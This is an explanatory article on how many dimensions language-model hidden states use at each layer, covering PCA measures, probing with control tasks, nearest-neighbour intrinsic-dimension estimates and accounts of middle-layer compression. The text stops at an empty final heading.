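# How many dimensions language models use at each layer: PCA measurements and the one-dimensional middle layer

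## What hidden states are and how they are examined

A language model turns each piece of a text into a list of numbers, revises the list at each layer, and uses the final version to predict the next piece. The list for a piece of text after a given layer is called its hidden state. This list is a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension for each number, usually hundreds or thousands. Researchers often use principal component analysis (PCA) to study how much of that space a model uses. PCA finds the directions along which a set of points spreads out most.

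In the middle layers of some models, one dimension accounts for most of the variance, which is the total spread of the hidden states. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, found that a single direction carries at least 90 percent of the variance halfway through GPT-2 (an OpenAI model from 2019), Pythia-6.9B (a research model) and Qwen2.5-1.5B (from Alibaba). Hidden states can still be used to tell most words apart, even though they differ almost entirely along one line in these layers. In a corpus with 7,848 different dictionary words, a simple linear classifier using Pythia-6.9B's hidden states identified the right one for about 86 percent of nouns and 93 percent of verbs. Those figures are averages over all layers, but accuracy falls almost linearly from the first layer to the last, so accuracy in the middle layers must be close to the average.

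### From a sentence to a prediction

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Qwen's *Key Concepts*, a documentation page for Alibaba's models, gives the example of "tokenization", which splits into "token" and "ization". A word split into two tokens has two hidden states at every layer, so anyone who studies words has to choose between them. GPT-2's tokenizer splits about 42 percent of the words in Li and Subramani's corpus, and they use the last token's hidden state to represent the whole word.

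Suppose a tokenizer splits "She walked home." into four tokens, one for each word and one for the full stop. The model looks up each token in an embedding table, which holds one vector for every entry in the vocabulary. At this stage, the vector for "walked" is the same whatever words surround it.

The layers then change the hidden state. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in Meta's Llama models, whose design strongly influenced Qwen and other open models. Each layer consists of an attention step and a feed-forward step.

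Attention moves information between tokens. For "walked", the model computes a query vector and compares it with the key vectors of "walked" itself and every token before it. The softmax function turns the results into weights that add up to one, and the output is the weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. In decoder models such as GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen and Llama, a token can't use information from later tokens, so "walked" can draw on "She" but not on "home".

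The feed-forward step, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each token's vector separately. It expands the vector, typically to three or four times its width, applies a non-linear function and reduces the result to the original width.

Neither step overwrites the vector. The model adds each output to what was there before:

$$h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(\mathrm{norm}(h_i))$$

Here $h_i$ is the vector of one token before step $i$, and $F_i$ is the attention or feed-forward computation (attention also uses the normalised vectors of earlier tokens). The running sum is called the residual stream, and a hidden state is its value at the end of a layer. The hidden state after layer 20 is the embedding plus the forty outputs added since, two per layer. A large number added in layer 2 is still in the sum at layer 20 unless a step in between cancels it.

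The "norm" in the formula is normalisation, a rescaling of the vector before each step. Leaving aside a learned scale factor for each coordinate, Llama-type models use

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

where $d$ is the width of the vector and $\lVert h\rVert$ its length. Every vector comes out with length $\sqrt{d}$, however long it was before. (GPT-2 has an older variant that first subtracts the mean of the coordinates.)

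An example with four coordinates shows the effect of this rescaling. The vector (1, 1, 1, 1) has length 2 and comes through unchanged, and (10, 10, 10, 10) also becomes (1, 1, 1, 1). But (1, 1, 1, 1000) becomes roughly (0.002, 0.002, 0.002, 2), which nearly erases the three smaller values. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) points out that what attention computes therefore depends mainly on a vector's direction, not its raw length. PCA of hidden states normally uses the raw sums, so the spread it measures may not match the differences that reach the next step.

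After the last layer, the model normalises the vector once more and multiplies it by a matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The final vector at "walked" gives the prediction for the next token, which might plausibly be "home". Training adjusts the model's weights so that the tokens that actually follow get higher probabilities.

The vector has the same number of coordinates at every layer (768 in GPT-2 Small and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B) because the model adds every output to the same sum. The layers of one model can therefore be compared directly. If its hidden states spread over 400 directions at one layer and 40 at another, the second layer would be using less of the same space. Raw counts are harder to compare between models, because 400 directions is more than half of the total in GPT-2 Small but about a tenth in Llama-3.1-8B.

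### The first token

Some tokenizers put a special token, called the start token or BOS (beginning of sequence), in front of the text. Llama 3 has one, listed in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. Qwen has none, and its training sequences don't begin with any fixed token. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) reports that Llama 2's developers added the start token before cutting the training text into chunks, so most chunks began with whatever token happened to fall there.

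In a decoder model, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. Nothing precedes a start token, so its hidden state at any given layer is exactly the same in every text. If there is no start token, the hidden state of the first ordinary token also depends only on that token, so it varies with the word that comes first.

The first token is also where massive activations usually occur. These are single values in a hidden state that are hundreds or thousands of times larger than typical ones. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) count a value as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, they found values of around 2,000 when the median was 0.2, always in the same two coordinates.

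An attention sink is a token that receives much of the attention although it carries little meaning. It too is usually the first token. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to softmax, which makes the attention weights add up to one even when no earlier token is relevant. They argue that the surplus goes to the first token because all later tokens can attend to it. When they replaced the first four tokens of a text with line breaks, the model still attended heavily to those positions.

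### Lexemes, inflections and probes

The words *walk*, *walked*, *jump* and *jumped* can be paired by dictionary word (*walk* with *walked*, *jump* with *jumped*) or by grammatical form (*walk* with *jump*, *walked* with *jumped*). The dictionary word is the lexeme, or lemma, and the grammatical form is the inflection. Li and Subramani, who use these four words as their example, took 54,816 nouns, verbs and adjectives in English sentences and labeled each with its lexeme and one of eight inflections: singular or plural for nouns; base form, past or third person for verbs; and positive, comparative or superlative for adjectives. The lexeme is much harder to guess than the inflection. Answering "singular" every time would be right for 36 percent of the words, but there are 7,848 lexemes, and always answering with the same one would rarely be right.

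To find out whether a hidden state contains either property, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes the hidden state as input and gives a label as output. The language model itself stays fixed. A linear probe has one weight per coordinate for each label. It multiplies the coordinates by the weights, adds up the results and picks the label with the highest total. Li and Subramani fitted theirs with ridge regression, which has a direct solution:

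$$W = (X^{\top}X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}Y$$

Each row of $X$ is a hidden state. The matching row of $Y$ has a 1 in the column of the correct label and 0 everywhere else, and $\lambda$ sets a penalty on large weights. Such a probe can rely on directions along which the hidden states vary very little by giving them large weights, which the penalty discourages but does not rule out. So in principle, a probe can be highly accurate even when the count of dimensions is very low. Its accuracy does not show whether later layers use the information it detects, and Li and Subramani acknowledge that their classifiers detect only correlations.

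An MLP probe puts a layer of non-linear units between the hidden state and the labels, so it can also learn distinctions that no flat boundary captures. If it succeeds where a linear probe fails, researchers usually conclude that the hidden state contains the property in a non-linear form. But the size of the MLP's middle layer also affects the comparison. Li and Subramani's MLP has 64 units there, so it has to reduce the hidden state to 64 numbers, while their linear probe does not. On noun lexemes, again averaged over layers, the MLP did better than the linear probe for GPT-2 Small (68 percent against 63) but clearly worse for Pythia-6.9B (77 percent against 86).

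High accuracy also doesn't establish what the probe has learned. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to label "walk" as a verb, but may have just memorised the label for that word without relying on anything grammatical. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed giving each word form a random label, keeping it the same wherever the word occurred, and training the same kind of probe on these labels. Grammar doesn't help with this control task, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones.

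The check made a large difference in their own experiments, which used part-of-speech labels and ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes are about equally accurate, but the MLP could memorise almost any labelling of the words, so its 97.3 is much weaker evidence of grammar in the hidden states. Switching from accuracy to selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer scored slightly higher than its second on accuracy (97.2 to 96.6) but much lower on selectivity (26.0 to 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may identify words more easily from the first layer, which makes memorising easier there. The same problem affects any ranking of a model's layers by probe accuracy.

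Researchers disagree about how much selectivity proves. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property, and low selectivity as inconclusive. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is rather trivial, because a lookup table solves it as well as possible without learning any parameters. The table returns the label each word had in training, or the most common label if the word is new. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that control accuracy measures only the probe. In its experiments, accuracy on the random labels dropped substantially when a model with random weights replaced the trained language model, so control accuracy must also depend on the hidden states.

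High control accuracy is itself evidence that the hidden state contains word identity, because a probe must distinguish "walked" from other words to give it its random label. The lexeme task also closely resembles its control, because most word forms go with a single lexeme out of thousands and a probe cannot predict a lexeme that was absent from its training data. Low selectivity on lexemes is therefore nearly guaranteed by the task and shouldn't be read as a loss of word identity. Inflection follows patterns that a probe can learn, so a probe trained on other past-tense forms can classify "jumped" without having seen it, but it can only guess an unseen word's random label.

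## How PCA turns hidden states into a number of dimensions

PCA takes a set of hidden states from one layer and returns a list of variances, one for each of several perpendicular directions. There are several ways to turn that list into a number of dimensions, and for the same hidden states they can give results as far apart as 1 and 800.

### From hidden states to variances

Vera (2026), in *Intention Collapse*, sets out the usual procedure. The first step is to collect $N$ hidden states at one layer and stack them in a matrix, with a row for each hidden state and a column for each coordinate. Subtracting the mean of each column moves the centre of the cloud of points to zero. The next step is to calculate the covariance matrix,

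$$C = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(h_i-\bar h)(h_i-\bar h)^{\top}$$

where $h_i$ is one hidden state and $\bar h$ is the mean. The entries on the diagonal of $C$ are the variances of the single coordinates. The other entries measure how far two coordinates rise and fall together.

The variance of the cloud along a unit vector $u$ is $u^{\top}Cu$. PC1 is the direction with the largest variance. Each later component is the direction with the largest variance among those at right angles to all the earlier ones, until there are as many components as coordinates. These directions are the eigenvectors of $C$, and the variances along them are its eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$, which add up to the total variance.

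Suppose a layer had only two coordinates, and three tokens had the hidden states (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). Centring them gives (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). All four entries of the covariance matrix are 1, and its eigenvalues are 2 and 0. Both coordinates vary, but always together, so all the variance lies along the diagonal and the hidden states occupy one dimension.

### From variances to a count

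Dividing each eigenvalue by the total gives its share of the variance, $p_j$. The PC1 share is $p_1$. To get k90, one adds up the shares from the largest downwards until they reach 90 percent:

$$k_{90} = \min\{k : p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_k \ge 0.9\}$$

k50 and k70 are defined the same way, with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7. Li and Subramani use thresholds from 50 to 95 percent and plot the count as a fraction of all components.

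If a cloud has variances 90, 5, 3, 1 and 1, the running totals are 90, 95, 98, 99 and 100. So k90 is 1, k95 is 2 and k99 is 4.

Two other measures need no threshold. The participation ratio is the square of the summed eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares, and the effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the shares:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j\Big)$$

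The participation ratio and the effective rank both equal 1 if a single direction has all the variance, and $n$ if $n$ directions share it equally. In between, they can be fractional. For the five variances above, the participation ratio is 10,000 divided by 8,136, or about 1.23. The entropy is about 0.44, which gives an effective rank of about 1.56. The effective rank is higher because squaring makes small variances count for very little in the participation ratio.

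The gap between the measures can be much wider, as the last row of this table shows:

| Variances | k50 | k70 | k90 | k99 | Participation ratio | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 5, 3, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1.23 | 1.56 |
| Five equal variances | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Half in one direction, the rest shared equally by 1,000 others | 1 | 401 | 801 | 981 | 4.0 | 63 |

In the last row, the first four directions hold only about half of the variance, although a participation ratio of 4 suggests a four-dimensional cloud. All six numbers are correct, but they differ because they give different weights to a long tail of small variances, which hidden states often have.

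When one direction holds nearly all the variance, the measures agree. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) reports a participation ratio of 1.09 and a k90 of 1 for the middle layer of a small Qwen2.5 model, and a ratio of 1.02 and a k99 of 1 for Qwen2.5-7B. Participation ratios this low almost determine the PC1 share $p_1$, because the ratio can't exceed $1/p_1^2$ and comes very close to it when $p_1$ is near 1. The two ratios correspond to PC1 shares of about 96 and 99 percent.

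k90 is 1 exactly when the PC1 share is at least 90 percent, however the remaining variance is distributed. Removing the 90 from the first example leaves 5, 3, 1 and 1, which have a k90 of 3 and a participation ratio of about 2.8. In a layer with thousands of coordinates, the remaining variance could be spread over hundreds of directions.

*Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (Hadfield, 2026) lists properties that any sensible measure of dimension should have. One is that a cloud with equal spread in $m$ directions and none in the others has dimension $m$. The participation ratio and the effective rank have this property, but k90 does not when $m$ is ten or more, because nine of ten equal variances make up 90 percent of the total.

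Matrix-based entropy is a close relative of the effective rank. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) calculates it from the singular values $\sigma_j$ of the matrix that has the hidden states as its rows:

$$H = -\sum_j q_j \ln q_j, \qquad q_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

Low entropy means a few directions dominate. If the hidden states are centred first, each $\sigma_j^2$ is $(N-1)\lambda_j$, so $q_j$ equals $p_j$ and $e^H$ is the effective rank. But this definition doesn't require centring, and the result can be very different without it.

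### Choices that change the count

The squared singular values of uncentred data measure distance from zero, so they include the length of the average hidden state as well as the spread around it. Suppose each hidden state is a fixed vector of length 100 plus variation that has variance 1 in each of ten directions. Centring removes the fixed vector and leaves ten equal variances, so k90 is 9 and the participation ratio is 10. Without centring, the fixed vector contributes 10,000 to the total and the variation contributes 10, so about 99.9 percent of the total lies along one direction and k90 is 1.

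The low count in this example comes from a vector that all the tokens share, which can't help distinguish them. In centred data, PC1 can dominate only if some hidden states differ along it. Researchers who report a collapse, which is a fall in the count to one or two dimensions in the middle layers, therefore need to say whether they subtracted the mean.

Rescaling the coordinates can have just as large an effect. If the variances 90, 5, 3, 1 and 1 belong to five uncorrelated coordinates, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation makes all five variances equal, and k90 rises from 1 to 5. The standard procedure keeps the original units, so a coordinate with very large values can determine the whole result.

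The count also depends on which hidden states go into the matrix. Li and Subramani pool single words from many sentences, which measures variation among words. Vera takes one vector per problem, at the last position of the prompt, which measures variation among problems. Using all the tokens of a single prompt measures variation among positions in one text. These three kinds of variation need not have the same dimension. Pooling tokens from many texts adds the differences between the texts' averages to the variation inside each text. Even one position per text can matter. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that leaving out the first token lowers the PC1 share in Llama-3.1-8B from 97 to 3 percent.

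*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton et al., 2026) gives an example of how much a threshold can hide when the true number of dimensions is known. The researchers trained small transformers on artificial sequences in which five independent hidden processes determined each token. To predict the next token, a model has to track the state of each process, which takes two numbers per process. It could track the five processes separately, in 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, or represent every combination of states jointly, in $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions.

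The researchers calculated how many dimensions PCA would count in each representation with a threshold of 95 percent of the variance. The separate representation needs all 10 of its dimensions, but the joint one needs only 135 of its 242. The other 107 are just as much a part of the representation, but together they hold less than 5 percent of the variance. The undercount did no harm in this experiment because the count in the trained model fell to about 10, far below both 135 and 242. It would matter more in a study that had to determine whether a model uses 135 dimensions or 242.

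Small samples lower the count too. After centring, the hidden states add up to zero, so the last one follows from the others and $N$ samples can span at most $N-1$ dimensions. Vera had 200 problems for each combination of model and benchmark, so the count could not exceed 199, even though the hidden states have thousands of coordinates. The count is too low even before it reaches this limit. If a cloud had equal variance in 4,096 directions, 200 random points from it would give a participation ratio of about 190.

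To check for this, Vera repeated the calculation with 25, 50, 100 and 150 problems and found that the main differences between prompting conditions remained. This supports the comparisons between conditions, but not the absolute numbers of dimensions. Sample size is less of a concern for the collapse in Li and Subramani's data. Their English corpus is large enough to put the ceiling far above the width of the models they studied, so a shortage of samples wouldn't explain a count of one dimension.

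### Counting dimensions from nearest neighbours

PCA measures how many straight directions a cloud of points extends along. If the points lie on a curved line or surface, this number can be larger than the number of coordinates needed to describe their positions.

A helix shaped like a bedspring has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because one number, the distance along the wire, locates any point on it. But if the helix has ten turns, a radius of 1 and a height of 2.45, it extends about equally in all three directions, and its principal components have roughly 36, 33 and 31 percent of the variance. Its k90 is 3 because no line or plane comes close to containing the helix, so PCA needs all three dimensions.

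Nearest-neighbour methods avoid this problem by using only short distances, over which a curve is almost straight. The most common one is TwoNN, which Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. For each point, it computes the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$, where $r_1$ is the distance to the nearest neighbour and $r_2$ is the distance to the second nearest.

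The ratio depends on the dimension because of the way volume grows. In $d$ dimensions, the volume of a ball is proportional to $r^d$. If the points are evenly scattered, the ball that reaches to the first neighbour and the shell between the first and second neighbours have volumes that follow the same exponential distribution, independently of each other. The density of the points affects both volumes equally, so it cancels when one is divided by the other. What remains is a distribution for $\mu$ that depends only on $d$:

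$$F(\mu) = 1 - \mu^{-d} \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad d = -\frac{\ln(1-F(\mu))}{\ln \mu}$$

Here $F(\mu)$ is the proportion of points whose ratio is at most $\mu$. The distances to the first and second neighbours become more similar as the dimension increases. On a line, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for half of the points, while in ten dimensions this happens for only about one point in a thousand.

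The method sorts the $N$ ratios and sets $F$ to $i/N$ for the $i$-th smallest. It then plots $-\ln(1-F)$ against $\ln\mu$ and fits a straight line through the origin. The slope of the line is the estimate of $d$.

Facco and colleagues leave out the largest tenth of the ratios because a few extreme ones can tilt the line. For a 20-dimensional cloud with many outliers, their estimate was 6.05 with all the ratios and 22.16 without the largest tenth. For 2,500 points on a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three-dimensional space, TwoNN gave a dimension of 2.01.

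The two kinds of measure give very different results in language models. In *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) found thousands of dimensions with PCA at a 99 percent threshold and about ten with TwoNN.

PCA can also give too few dimensions. For example, points could be scattered evenly through the volume of a straight cable 100 metres long and 2 centimetres thick. Almost all the variance lies along the cable's length, so k90 and k99 are both 1, but it takes three numbers to specify where a point is inside the cable. With a million points, most nearest neighbours are a few millimetres apart. That is small compared with the cable's thickness, so neighbours differ in all three directions and TwoNN gives an answer near 3. Similarly, PCA could give one dimension for a cloud of hidden states with one very stretched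 direction, even if a local method gives many.

TwoNN's estimate depends on how densely the points fill the space. With only 100 points in the cable, neighbours would be about a metre apart, the cable's thickness would not affect the distances, and the estimate would be about 1. With 100 points on the helix, the average gap along the wire is about 0.63, but neighbouring turns are only 0.245 apart. Many nearest neighbours would then lie on a different turn, and the estimate would move towards 2, the dimension of the cylinder around which the wire winds.

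Noise can raise the estimated dimension when samples are dense. Facco and colleagues scattered 50,000 points on a flat sheet and added slight noise in 20 other directions. Samples of around 1,000 points gave the expected dimension of 2. In larger samples, the nearest neighbours were so close together that the noise affected their distances, and the estimate rose. They recommend repeating the estimate on smaller and smaller samples and looking for a range where it stays constant. In *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021) reach larger scales without discarding points by using the distances to more remote neighbours. This also makes their estimators, Cride and Gride, less sensitive to noise.

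Other local estimators use more of each point's neighbourhood. The maximum-likelihood estimator (MLE) fits a model of evenly scattered points to the distances of several neighbours. Persistent-homology dimension accounts for how the points connect at many scales. *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues, 2026) compared four local estimators, including TwoNN, on the hidden states of individual texts. Their estimates were all correlated, but TwoNN differed most from the others, and the researchers chose persistent homology as their main measure.

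Researchers disagree about whether TwoNN's estimates tend to be too high or too low. Facco and colleagues found that it overestimated the dimension of Gaussian clouds and sharp-edged cubes. Hadfield found that it underestimated the dimension of artificial data whose true dimension was known, and describes this as apparently well known. An estimate of ten is therefore good evidence that the dimension is far below a thousand, but weak evidence that it isn't twelve.

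### What "effective dimension" meant, and what PCA bounds

Li and Subramani trace their method to *Can Unconditional Language Models Recover Arbitrary Sentences?* (Subramani, Bowman and Cho, 2019). That paper introduced the term "effective dimension", but it contains no PCA, and the upper bound it describes is different from the one Li and Subramani attribute to it. They say it approximated effective dimension with PCA and noted that the approximation is an upper bound.

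The 2019 experiments asked how large a vector has to be to make a language model reproduce a given sentence. The models were LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time and updates a running state. Subramani and colleagues kept each model fixed and added a vector $z$ to its state at every step. They adjusted $z$ to make the target sentence as probable as possible, then let the model generate text and counted how many tokens matched. The effective dimension was the smallest size of $z$ for which the average match exceeded a chosen level $\tau$:

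$$\hat d(\tau) = \min\{d' : \text{average match with } z \text{ of size } d' > \tau\}$$

For their largest model, vectors of 2,048 numbers recovered 75 percent of the tokens and vectors of 4,096 recovered 99 percent. The researchers called their results upper bounds for a reason unrelated to variance. Either the search for $z$ or the search for the most probable sentence could fail, so a vector of 2,048 numbers might have worked if the search had found the right one.

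A year later, Subramani and Suresh (2020), in *Discovering Useful Sentence Representations from Large Pretrained Language Models*, repeated the experiment with GPT-2 and added a PCA of the vectors that recovered the sentences. About 600 of the 768 components explained almost 95 percent of the variance, and vectors of 576 numbers were enough to recover the sentences almost perfectly. They concluded that the intrinsic dimension was about 768. But they hadn't taken these vectors from the model's own computation; they had found them by optimisation and added them from outside. Li and Subramani instead apply PCA to the hidden states that a model computes when it reads a text.

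Whether PCA gives an upper bound depends on the quantity being bounded, and there's no reason to expect one for effective dimension under the 2019 definition. The smallest LSTM had a state of 1,024 numbers, so PCA of its states could never return more than 1,024. Yet its best recovery came with vectors of 8,192 numbers, which the model could use by attending to different parts of the vector at different steps. The comparison isn't conclusive, because 8,192 may itself be too high and the match improved only from 64.5 to 73 percent between the two sizes, but it does show that a PCA count isn't automatically above the effective dimension.

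With a threshold of 100 percent, PCA does give an upper bound on intrinsic dimension. A surface with $m$ dimensions can't fit into a flat space with fewer than $m$, so with enough samples the number of non-zero eigenvalues is at least $m$. This bound has little practical use because even slight noise in every coordinate makes all the eigenvalues non-zero, which raises the bound to the full width of the model.

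The guarantee doesn't hold at any lower threshold. Ten equal variances give a k90 of 9, and the cable has a k99 of 1 although its dimension is 3. In practice, a PCA count can still be far above the local estimate, as it was for Lee and colleagues. It can fall far below the local estimate when one direction dominates the variance, as in the middle layers of GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5. A k90 of 1 in those layers is compatible with an intrinsic dimension of 1, 10 or 100.

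## The view that middle layers compress text and keep its grammar

In the first version of their paper, from June 2025, Li and Subramani interpreted the collapse as the middle layers compressing the hidden states into a "tight subspace", a small set of directions in which a word's inflection stays easy to read. In their view, the lexeme becomes entangled with other information, which makes it harder for a linear probe to identify. The later layers then spread the hidden states out again so that the model can produce its output.

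### Why grammar would survive the squeeze

Inflection helps predict the next word. After "the dogs", the verb can be "are" or "bark" but not "is" or "barks", and other plural subjects also need plural verbs. A model that records "plural" in one consistent way can therefore use it in a huge number of sentences. The lexeme also helps, since "dogs" makes "bark" more likely than "cars" does, but each lexeme has its own effects. Li and Subramani suggest that models keep grammatical features because these limit which word forms can appear, and that models move away from the identity of single words as the hidden states take in more context.

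Inflection also takes up much less room than lexemes do. Naming one of eight inflections takes three bits of information, while naming one of 7,848 lexemes takes almost 13. Eight points can all be equally far from each other in seven dimensions, but 7,848 points would need 7,847 dimensions, almost twice the width of Llama-3.1-8B. A model can tell words apart without equal distances, so it can fit many lexemes into fewer dimensions, but they get more crowded as the number of dimensions falls. Compressing thousands of dimensions into a few dozen could therefore leave inflection almost untouched and make lexemes much harder to separate.

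The argument is weaker for compression to one dimension. Eight inflections are also hard to separate along a line, especially with a linear probe fitted by ridge regression, which tends to miss categories that lie between others. If a probe can still read inflection easily when k90 is 1, most of the evidence for inflection probably lies in the remaining 10 percent of the variance. In that case, the model would store its grammar mainly outside the dominant direction, and we could learn little from the low k90 about how it does so.

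Li and Subramani also probed versions of Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-2-7B (a model from the Allen Institute for AI) saved at different points in training. The probes could easily read inflection from the earliest versions onwards, while their accuracy on lexemes started high and then declined. This fits the idea that models learn to discard word identity and keep grammar. But the decline also happened in OLMo-2-7B, which has no middle-layer collapse, so the collapse can't be the only cause.

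They also tested whether a few directions control inflection. They calculated the difference between the average hidden states of two inflections, such as singular and plural, and added a scaled version of it to the hidden states of 1,000 words. In most models, this steering changed the probe's prediction 98 to 100 percent of the time at every layer. The inflection that the probe detects therefore seems to lie along a few directions, but they didn't test whether the model's own predictions changed. The main exception was DeBERTa-v3-Large, where steering suddenly became less effective about three quarters of the way through the layers. This doesn't fit the paper's summary that steering is less effective in strongly compressed layers, because DeBERTa doesn't have a collapse.

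A later version of the paper drops the phrase "tight subspace". It still concludes that models trade lexical identity for "compact, predictive representations", but it connects the collapse with unusually large values in a few coordinates. It also mentions a simpler explanation for the probe results, which is that lexemes may just be harder to classify, since there are far more lexemes than inflections and rare words account for most of the errors. The June text counted OLMo-2 among the collapsing models, even though its table listed 2,279 components for that model. The later version puts it among the models that compress gradually.

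### Compression as an information bottleneck

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) make a broader case for compression that doesn't depend on grammar. They started by asking which layer gives the best embeddings, which are vectors that each represent a whole text. People use embeddings to search, sort and compare documents, and usually take them from the final layer.

They tested every layer on 32 English tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB): ten on classification, nine on sentence similarity, six on clustering, four on reranking search results and three on judging pairs of texts. The models included Pythia, Llama 3, the bidirectional model BERT, and Mamba, which processes text with a recurrent update instead of attention. In nearly every task, an intermediate layer did better than the final one. The average improvement was between 2 and 16 percentage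 points, and the best layer was often near the middle.

Comparing the best of many layers with one fixed layer favours the intermediate layers, because some of them will score well by luck. Skean and colleagues address this in the slides for their July 2025 ICML conference talk. They report that picking the layer with the lowest entropy, which requires no labelled data, improves performance by 5 to 10 percent. On one slide, they summarise the pattern as "Low Entropy = High Performance" in autoregressive transformers, the models that predict each token from the ones before it.

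The entropy here is the matrix-based entropy used in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*. It is low when a few directions dominate. Skean and colleagues define a family of such measures with an adjustable order $\alpha$. They typically use $\alpha = 1$, which gives this same entropy; $\alpha = 2$ would give the logarithm of the participation ratio, calculated without centring. They call the result prompt entropy when the rows of the matrix are the tokens of one text, and dataset entropy when each row is the average hidden state of a different text.

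Prompt entropy therefore measures how much the token vectors within one text differ, unlike Li and Subramani's count, which compares words across a corpus. This helps explain how a layer could have both low prompt entropy and good embeddings. If every token's vector in an article about whales encoded the article's topic, the vectors would be more alike, but their average would still be easy to distinguish from the average for an article about trains.

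Skean and colleagues calculated prompt entropy on Wikipedia articles and found that it fell sharply in the middle layers of Pythia-410M. It stayed high throughout BERT, and it varied less across layers in Mamba than in Pythia. Among Pythia models from 14 million to 1 billion parameters, larger models had deeper dips. The dip in Pythia-410M grew during training.

To explain the dip, they invoke the information bottleneck, the idea that a good representation keeps what is useful for a prediction and discards the rest. In its standard form, the theory looks for a representation $T$ of an input $X$ that minimises

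$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y)$$

where $Y$ is the thing to predict, $I$ is mutual information (how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another) and $\beta$ sets how much the prediction matters. For a language model, $X$ would be the text so far, $T$ a middle-layer hidden state and $Y$ the text that follows. The exact spelling of an earlier word might be expendable, while its topic and grammatical role would be worth keeping.

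Some of Skean and colleagues' experiments fit this explanation well. When they replaced more and more tokens in a text with repeats of other tokens from the same text, prompt entropy fell sharply in the middle layers of Pythia-410M, as it should if those layers remove redundancy. Replacing tokens with random ones raised entropy mainly in the first few layers, which suggests that later layers filter out some of the noise. Among image models, AIM, which predicts an image one patch at a time, had both an entropy dip and its best accuracy in the middle layers, while four models trained by other methods became steadily more accurate up to the final layer. They conclude that autoregressive training causes the bottleneck, whether the data are words or images.

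Mamba is a problem for that conclusion, because it also learns by predicting the next token but compresses much less than Pythia, so the architecture must matter too. BERT's intermediate layers also gave better embeddings than its final layer, although their entropy didn't dip strongly. A final layer may do worse because it specialises in the model's training task, a possibility Skean and colleagues mention. If so, the middle layers' advantage doesn't require compression.

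The link between entropy and performance is also weaker than this view implies. Across the layers of Pythia-410M, task scores correlated particularly strongly with three other measures: the curvature of the path from token to token, and two measures of how little a hidden state changes when someone adds typos to the text. Many quantities rise or fall towards the middle of a network, so they will correlate across layers even if none causes another. Less compression also sometimes seems to help. Qwen2.5-Math, which had extra training on mathematics and step-by-step reasoning, kept a higher prompt entropy than the ordinary Qwen2.5. In their slides, Skean and colleagues cite follow-up work in which Seq-VCR, a method for preventing collapse in intermediate layers, improved a model's performance on maths word problems.

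Low entropy also doesn't show that a layer has discarded information. Suppose a cloud of hidden states has equal variance in ten directions, so that its effective rank is 10. Stretching the cloud by a factor of 100 along one direction gives that direction 99.9 percent of the variance and lowers the effective rank to about 1.01. No information is lost, because dividing by 100 along that direction restores every point exactly. The stretch lowers matrix-based entropy, which depends on the relative sizes of the variances, but it doesn't change mutual information, which is the quantity the information bottleneck concerns. To show that a layer discards something, researchers would have to show that they can't recover it from the hidden states.

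One of the paper's measurements suggests that stretching may be involved. Skean and colleagues calculated entropy at several points inside each layer and found that the outputs of attention and the MLP were often only mildly compressed. Entropy dropped markedly when the model added these outputs to the residual stream. The researchers interpret the addition as a noise filter, but adding to a sum that already contains a very large component would have the same effect on entropy without any filtering. They leave the cause of the compression to future research.

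### Mix, compress, refine

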